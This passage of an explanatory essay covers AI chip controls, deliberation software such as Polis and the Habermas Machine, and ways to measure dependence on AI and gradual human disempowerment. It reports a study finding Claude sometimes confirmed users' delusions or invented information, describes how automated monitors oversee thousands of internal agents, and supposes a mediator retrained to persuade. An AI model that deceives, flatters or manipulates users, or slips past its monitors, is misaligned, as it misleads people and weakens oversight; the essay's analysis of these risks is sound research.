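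In Alexander's summary, the plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either China or the United States halt them at any time. The aim is a deal that neither side could break.

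Alexander compared these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies that handle them have to register and pass inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. The controls are a nuisance for doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but in his view they have not made America a surveillance state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. He guessed that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in less than two months.

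Alexander also argued that the rules would not reach ordinary devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, and phones and laptops contain much weaker chips. Plan A estimates that somebody would need to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which would be hard to do in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the plan's options would include limiting production or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander accepted that Plan A would restrict freedom in one real way, by forbidding companies to train new open-weight models (those that anyone can download) after 2030.

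This is a fairly strong answer to people who fear that the government would monitor their own computers. The comparison with medicines works less well for the halting software, because the agency that inspects an American pharmacy can't close pharmacies in China. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote shut-off. He rates remote shut-off as technically requiring R&D but politically speculative, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them. Under Plan A the power is at least mutual, since China and the United States could each halt the other's chips. But the threat would be unequal if one economy relied on AI much more than the other. If the rules also applied in other countries, India or France could lose the use of its data centres because of a dispute it had no part in.

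Plan A's software would be a kill switch that both governments knew about and could use. To win support in Washington, however, the Chip Security Act's sponsors promised that it wouldn't require kill switches, and Nvidia has also rejected them. Experience with tracking exported chips may improve landmarks and registers, but it does little to prepare companies or governments for shared control.

### Chips already in use

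Location checks could be added to some existing chips quickly. Petrie, who used to write firmware (a device's built-in software) at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia could probably add them with a modest firmware update, since the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. Owners would have to install the update. In the June draft of the Chip Security Act, the requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip already in a foreign data centre would probably not be covered unless it moved again, although Huizenga's text also lets the Secretary verify the location of chips exported earlier.

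Rule-enforcing hardware is much harder to add to existing chips. The guarantee processor and enclosure are separate from the AI chip, so engineers might be able to install them around chips already in use, but they would have to do this by hand in data centres that need those chips running. Without such retrofitting, governments would have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones.

Old chips could still be used to break a fixed computing limit years after every new chip had a guarantee processor. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only about 6% of the total after four years. That might be a small enough share if the danger came only from the largest models of the day. But a limit such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP is a fixed amount, and 10,000 old H100s could exceed it in 28 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to track the old chips until their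 owners scrapped them, using the same external sensors and recomputation that data centres would need without any special hardware.

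## Software for group decisions

Cryptography can enforce a rule once enough key holders have signed it, but the key holders first have to agree on the rule. Delay is a problem because a fixed computing limit allows more capable AI systems every year as algorithms improve.

Groups that decide slowly or badly cannot adjust the incentives their members face, even when every member would welcome a change. Software that finds points of agreement might help. Polis gathers short statements and votes from hundreds or thousands of people and picks out the statements that opposing camps both accept. The Habermas Machine uses language models to draft a statement that a small group can endorse.

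### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source web application from 2012. An organiser poses an open question, and participants write short statements in response. They also see other people's statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass on each. Participants cannot reply directly to a statement, which makes it harder to take the conversation off topic.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the system's makers, describes how the software turns votes into a map of opinion. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then finds the two directions along which people's votes vary most and uses them as the axes of the map, so that people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five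 opinion groups.

The software then gives each statement a "group-aware consensus" score. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with the statement:

(agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2).

It multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they keep a single vote from moving it to zero or one. The table compares two statements, each with ten supporters among twenty voters.

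| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9/12 × 3/12 = 0.19 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6/12 × 6/12 = 0.25 |

An ordinary poll would report a tie. Polis ranks B higher because A owes most of its support to one side.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small group can keep a statement's score low. Suppose a conversation has two groups of 100 people and one group of ten. If everyone in the large groups accepts a statement and everyone in the small group rejects it, the statement has 95% support overall but scores only 0.08. A statement that wins 75 votes in each large group and 8 in the small one has 75% support and scores 0.42. This scoring method protects minorities, but it also lets a few united opponents hold back an idea that almost everyone else likes.

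When groups differ in size, multiplying their agreement rates can also give a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support a higher score than one with majority support in both groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 accept. If 60% of each group agrees, the score is 0.36, ignoring the added 1 and 2. If 30 people from each group agree, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one, the score rises to 0.43. The score in effect counts pairs of supporters from opposite groups, and there are 900 such pairs in the second case but only 756 in the first.

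Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate among the groups, so it would rank the even split higher. Organisers usually fix Remesh's groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians.

Blair and colleagues object mainly to relying on a single division into groups, since people who oppose each other on one issue may be allies on another. One of their alternatives, which needs no fixed groups, looks at every pair of people who accept a statement and sums the share of all statements on which each pair voted differently. Two supporters who disagree on eight statements in ten add 0.8 to the total, while two who disagree on only one add 0.1. In tests on real votes, their measures gave much steadier rankings than Polis's method when some votes were missing, which is common because most participants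 vote on only a small part of a conversation.

### Taiwan's conversation about Uber

Polis had its first large test in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding whether and how to allow Uber. Members of g0v, a community of civic technologists, had set up vTaiwan to let the public help write regulations. Its facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider public.

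Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98. The software dropped anyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, and the remaining 1,238 people fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against it.

Both groups nevertheless agreed on several points, including that drivers should carry liability insurance, that regulation should be fair and that safety came first. Nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally. Agreement depended heavily on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that the taxi service could be better. Pollsters using fixed questions could easily have asked about manners and found only conflict.

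Taiwanese organisers have also used a threshold for "rough consensus". According to a transcript in the archive SayIt, when a conversation has two groups, a statement needs support equal to all of the larger group and half of the smaller one. That is 80% of participants if the groups split six to four, and 90% if they split eight to two. The speaker said that no statement had ever reached 100%, and that the highest had reached 95% or 96%.

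According to Blair and colleagues, the Polis conversation informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-hailing. It is hard to tell how much Polis contributed, because vTaiwan also held face-to-face talks and nobody ran the process without the software for comparison. Small and colleagues quote outside researchers who thought the main difficulty would be persuading governments to turn opinions gathered this way into law.

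Small and colleagues say Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, and works poorly for narrow yes-or-no questions or for ranking options. It is therefore better suited to consulting the public, or perhaps the staff of a whole industry, than to negotiations between a few delegates.

### A constitution written by the public

Companies that build language models decide how those models should behave, and the people affected have little say. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles to judge which of two answers is better. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write such a list.

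The researchers recruited 1,002 adults, matched to the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation reduced the statements to 275.

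Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score and kept enough to cover 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. Since Polis had found two opinion groups, a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The team then merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

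About half of the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public placed more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds, so the differences between the two models should come from the constitutions.

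| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo points, a chess rating scale on which the gap between two ratings predicts a win rate. The 22-point gap in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and it means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The paper's abstract calls the two models equivalent on this measure, which fairly describes the size of the gap but leaves out its direction.

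The public's model had lower bias scores than the other model in all nine categories of a social stereotype test, with an especially large difference on disability. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public's model more often declined to take a side.

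Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which may be the hardest part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The 85% threshold makes this less worrying than a bare majority would. But it also filters out whatever people disagree about, so the experiment is weak evidence that Polis can settle conflicts over how AI should behave.

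### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine works with much smaller groups, and it writes its own statements instead of choosing among those that participants wrote. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind from two language models. A discussion takes about 15 minutes and goes through these steps:

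1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The generative model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. The personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings, in which each member has one vote, to choose which drafts to show the group.
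5. The members rank those statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The models use the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank these too.

For the election, Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that near-identical drafts cannot distort. Suppose three members of a group would accept a compromise and two prefer a one-sided statement. Under a rule that counts only first choices, if the model wrote three almost identical versions of the compromise, each might get one vote and the one-sided statement would win with two.

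The researchers tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a human mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, but the mediators were not professionals and had no critique round. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group or whether they included the minority's view. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

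Participants' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly what would happen if one person did this in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

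Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to explain the change. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not increase. An exploratory analysis found the same kind of convergence in discussions where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the benefit comes from mediation in general and that AI mainly makes it cheaper.

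The machine took minority views into account. Members with minority views made up 29% of groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. Participants' own views still moved more often towards the majority than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who represented the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually include, and the Habermas Machine can't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes standards for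 such tools, notes in a sample system card that the machine seeks common ground among people who are already informed and does not inform them.

### Trials and deployments since 2024

The system's developers observed in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) that researchers had demonstrated many such tools but done relatively little to measure how well they work. The evidence for the Habermas Machine still seems to come mainly from the developers' own experiments, though other groups have since tested related ideas.

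*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups that had to choose the best candidate when the relevant facts were split among members. Groups often do this badly because people repeat what everyone already knows. A language model that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the facts that favoured the right candidate. In half of these groups, two or three members ended up with access to all of that candidate's exceptional qualities. The reason for the better result is uncertain, because these groups did not send clearly more messages with specific information than groups in which the model helped members individually.

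*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan collected views on AI governance in Taiwan through Polis, then brought people together to discuss the five most divisive statements. Polarisation fell, though by different amounts for different statements. Polis is usually used to find agreement, but here it was used to choose which disagreements to discuss.

Organisations outside government have also begun consulting the public at larger scale. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the non-profit held six dialogues in 2025 about people's hopes and fears for AI, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, from Google's Jigsaw, describes a project in which more than 2,500 Americans talked about their beliefs, then voted on propositions that AI had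 drawn from the conversations. Both accounts come from the organisers, so they are better evidence of reach than of results.

Tessler and colleagues tested their system in groups of five people, far smaller than these projects. They expected newer models to handle a thousand opinions at once but did not test this. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the main limit is now the work people must do to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, rather than the model's capacity. It proposes that each person delegate this work to an AI representative.

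That would save time, but language models may be poor substitutes for people in a discussion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, giving each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. In the most comparable tests, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. The agents' consensus also did not indicate that their answers were correct. A government that consulted only simulated citizens could wrongly conclude that a proposal had broad support.

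### Power over the agenda

Whoever summarises a debate can influence its outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, lists biased summaries, opaque processes and private control of the infrastructure among the risks of AI in public deliberation. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) discusses similar risks of adding language models to Polis.

Polis gave its organisers considerable power even without language models, because they chose the question, wrote the opening statements and decided which contributions to remove. Moderators in Taiwan kept about half of the statements, while Huang and colleagues kept about a quarter. Huang and colleagues removed the proposal that "the AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, reasoning that a change to the constitution could not give a model that ability. But the proposal was also a demand about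 how AI should behave. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis depends on benevolent moderators.

Defenders can point out that every meeting has a chair and that software leaves better records than most chairs do. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their calculations, so a critic can apply a different score or restore a deleted statement. The Habermas Machine adds a further check by having participants rank its drafts and criticise the winner. But they can only choose among the drafts it offers, so if none mentions an option, a participant has to notice the omission and raise it in a critique.

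Some critics also question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. The developers answer that "common ground" means propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe them. A group statement can therefore describe a disagreement accurately, and the group can then vote or negotiate on a narrower question.

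Another response is to produce several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) combines language models with voting theory to choose a short list that represents a population. Suppose 100 people need five statements, each representing 20 of them. The list is fair unless some 20 people would all rate a missing statement at a certain level, such as "strongly agree", while each of them rates their own assigned statement lower. The software finds the statement that some 20 people would support most strongly, adds it to the list, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the process with everyone else.

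The paper proves that this works if the language model answers every query perfectly. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) extends the proof to models that make limited errors, though the guarantee weakens as the errors grow. It also lets statements take up different shares of a fixed limit, such as total length, so a statement that takes up a tenth of the limit has to represent a tenth of the people. The 2023 paper also considered spreading each person's representation over several statements, but rejected the idea because it would produce vague, inoffensive ones. A single consensus statement carries the same risk, since a vague statement can easily win everyone's approval.

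### Authority and persuasion

Even a precise agreement changes little if nobody with power acts on it. In Taiwan and at Anthropic, the organisation in charge had chosen to ask the public, but software cannot oblige a government or company to accept the answer. A shared statement might still help in an assurance game, where a public record showing that most people on both sides support a limit could be enough for both sides to adopt it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need verification or commitments.

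Votes also become less reliable when the stakes are real. Nothing depended on the outcome of the British discussions, so participants had little reason to misrepresent their views. A negotiator might exaggerate a critique to get a more favourable next draft, and the machine tends to give dissenters extra weight after critiques, which could reward this. Tessler and colleagues suggest contract negotiation and conflict resolution as possible uses, but they did not test the system on people bargaining over something they wanted.

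Skill at finding agreement may also help with persuasion. Tessler told the press that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to the Equality by Lot blog post *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). However, he and his colleagues trained it to produce statements that people would endorse, and people who endorsed a statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group. Someone who wanted to promote a particular policy could keep the design and train the reward model to predict which statements shift opinion towards it.

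Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in the citizens' assembly. They measured how often the machine's statements leaned towards a position and compared this with how many people later moved to it. They found no significant relationship (*p* = 0.15), but the estimate was positive and the sample was small enough that the test could have missed a modest effect. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a different tool, which helps people examine their own views before a discussion. The overall change in opinion was no different from that in two other conditions. This suggests that the tool did not systematically steer people, although the average could hide influence that pushed people in opposite directions.

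Human mediators also influence people, and they are harder to test on thousands of discussions beforehand. With software, outsiders could run the same questions through several models and compare the drafts. The attestation methods described earlier could let participants confirm that outsiders had tested the model mediating their discussion. The organisers would still choose the question and decide whom to invite.

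## Measuring dependence on AI and the loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take away people's ability to influence decisions without any system rebelling against its makers. Consulting people would then no longer matter, because their answers could not affect what happens. The change might be so slow that people would recognise it only by comparing measurements taken years apart, and few such measurements exist.

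### Why institutions respond to people

Kulveit and colleagues first asked why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A less visible reason, which Kulveit and colleagues thought might matter more, is that these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

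If AI systems could do nearly all of this work, companies and governments would need people less. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to cheaper rivals. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues compared such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Automating security forces would also remove the officers who might refuse an order. The risk is structural because one company or government that held back would change little.

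Protecting people's influence over one system, such as the economy, can weaken their influence over another, such as the state. Suppose AI replaced most workers, and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they wanted, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguished a relative loss of power, in which people might grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy and leave them struggling to afford necessities.

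All of this is a forecast, and it depends heavily on AI coming to do almost everything that people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped halfway, companies and governments would still need people for the work AI couldn't do. Researchers need to know what to measure to check the forecast early, and Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their four lines of response.

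### Delegation, exposure and influence

"Dependence on AI" can mean how much work people delegate to AI, how much worse they would do without it, or how little influence they still have over the results. These can change separately, so each needs its own measure.

Suppose a translation agency produces 80 pages a day before it adopts AI and 100 with it. Then the AI service shuts down for a week, and the agency produces only 70 pages a day because its translators are out of practice. The gain from AI was 100 − 80 = 20 pages a day, but losing it reduces output by 100 − 70 = 30 pages a day. This loss is the agency's exposure, and it measures the agency's dependence on AI. The 10-page difference is due to lost skill, which the agency would miss if it compared only its output before and after adoption.

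Adopting AI could still be a good decision. If the service is unavailable on a fraction *r* of days, the agency averages 100 − 30*r* pages a day, which is more than 80 as long as *r* is below two thirds. Bargaining is the bigger danger. A supplier that threatened to cut off the service could charge almost the value of 30 pages a day, and the agency would still be better off paying. It would then keep little more than 70 pages' worth, less than it had before it used AI. Exposure can therefore reduce people's influence even if the AI does exactly what they ask. A country whose rival can halt its chips could lose influence in the same way.

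The page counts don't show how much work the agency delegated, since its translators might have let AI draft every page or used it only to look up words. They also don't show how much influence people kept, which depends on whether the translators can still change a sentence they think is wrong and whether the agency still decides what it publishes.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Some of the few real measurements of lost skill come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials have consistently found that AI raises this rate while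 doctors are using it. Much of the gain comes from very small growths, and it is still unclear whether finding them prevents deaths.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. It also advises caution because the study did not assign patients at random, and the difference could reflect the season or a change in the kind of patient.

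A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate. The table shows both studies alongside the translation agency. The last three columns are calculated by subtraction, and the hospital figures are percentages of procedures.

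| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again | Gain | Exposure | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agency | 80 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4 | – | 22.4 | – | – | 6.0 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 | 3.2 | −4.4 |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors seem to have become better even without AI, but most of that improvement disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between patients and doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All three had below-average detection rates at the start, so their doing so few raised the group's average. The study also had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI. Doctors might be expected to improve with more than a year of extra practice, so a flat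 result could hide some lost learning.

Among the experienced doctors, the change between the first and last phases was small, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The range for the Polish result is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Because these ranges overlap, the two studies may be less contradictory than they look. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and people who don't benefit from a tool have little reason to start relying on it.

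Tests of individual doctors also can't detect a skill that nobody learns in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues expected firms and workers to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon replace. Other professions show early signs of this. In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its business customers. One law firm said its junior lawyers were losing the chance to learn by drafting, because AI now wrote the first version of some documents. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese summary of the interviews, the firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. About two thirds of the companies said they had hired fewer people because of AI, although ten had hired more. Anthropic's customers probably use AI more than most firms do.

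### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

Delegation is easier to count than lost skill, because computers record much of the work that people give them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface involved automation, often the delegation of a whole task. Because this is a percentage of AI use, it doesn't measure how much of a company's work AI does. A company that used Claude only to automate one minor task would have a rate of 100%.

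Anthropic has tried to estimate how much of its own research and development is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index places each kind of work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

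At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, so the index depends heavily on how Anthropic distinguishes directing an AI closely from supervising it. If raters moved a tenth of the AL3 work up one level, the index would rise from 26% to about 32% even if people worked no differently. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings by examining internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. These problems alone are unlikely to explain a shift as large as the one since February, but they could explain small monthly changes.

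The same release gives some idea of how much human attention AI agents still get. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. Automatic monitors checked every action and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People looked at about 50 of the most serious, or one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be enough if the monitors choose well, but human influence over the agents then depends on the monitors.

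The index measures delegation, and a critic could reasonably object that people often mistake delegation for dependence. If Anthropic switched Claude off tomorrow, its work might continue almost as fast as before, or it might stop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has come closer to measuring the difference. It worked with the company from August to October 2026 and had access to unpublished model results and records of computing use. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

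As a rough calculation, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI's recent contribution the pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2, a loss of more than a third. The actual loss could be larger, because the company was already using AI during the earlier period and its staff may have lost skills since. It could be smaller if METR's index overstates progress. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may have improved more than in general.

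### Who does the measuring

Anthropic chose what the index would count and has something to gain from the result, since high automation might impress investors and low automation might reassure regulators. Its earlier evidence about automation was poor. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample and the breadth and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work.

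In informal Slack polls cited in the later study, some Anthropic employees thought that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was 1.9 times faster. Both could be true, because a researcher who finishes one task quickly may still wait for a training run or a colleague's decision. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The employees' estimate would still be a very poor measure of the company's dependence on AI.

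Outsiders can correct such errors, but only if they can show their evidence. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that readers would therefore have to trust its judgement more than usual. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of employees. Several groups that reached similar estimates independently would be more convincing than one, even if none of them could publish everything.

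### Distorted beliefs and choices in conversations

Influence also matters in private life, where people increasingly ask AI for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four lead authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. On this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want.

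A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". No one read the conversations without permission.

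Severe cases in which Claude did something like confirm a user's delusion or invent information occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or their personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

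Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote that they later regretted. They consider these figures lower bounds, because many people who regret taking advice never come back to say so.

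The figures could also be too high. The larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Even a few false positives matter when events are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, the measured rate would be about 0.1% even if the true rate were zero. The comparison between subjects is more reliable than the absolute rates, unless the model makes more mistakes in some subjects than in others.

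In conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, because the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations the model had flagged. Companies often use such ratings to train their models, but the ratings cannot also measure influence if people like some of the conversations that reduce it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that many people simply want to defer to someone else.

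*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers between January and May 2025 about how much control they want at work, using a five-point Human Agency Scale. The scale runs from the AI driving the task to the person driving it, with equal partnership in the middle. Workers generally welcomed automation of repetitive, low-value tasks. The most common pattern across occupations was an inverted U, with the middle of the scale more popular than either end. The researchers warned that workers may not know what AI agents can do, which is a bigger problem for answers from early 2025 than it would be for a survey today.

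Researchers can measure people's influence by comparing how much control they say they want in surveys with how much they have. For example, if nurses want an equal partnership with their hospital's software on a task and the software does it almost alone, the gap is one or two points on the scale. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) collected part of the necessary data by asking workers and the developers who build AI for them the same question about control. The answers could show whether developers plan to give workers less control than the workers want.

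### Warning signs in the economy and the state

None of these studies covers a whole society. The most obvious indicator for the economy is labour's share of income, the part of a country's output paid for work. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in the United States, where it has been stable for over a century. Consumer spending has been fairly steady at about 70% of output. Neither figure showed any sign of disempowerment when they wrote in January 2025.

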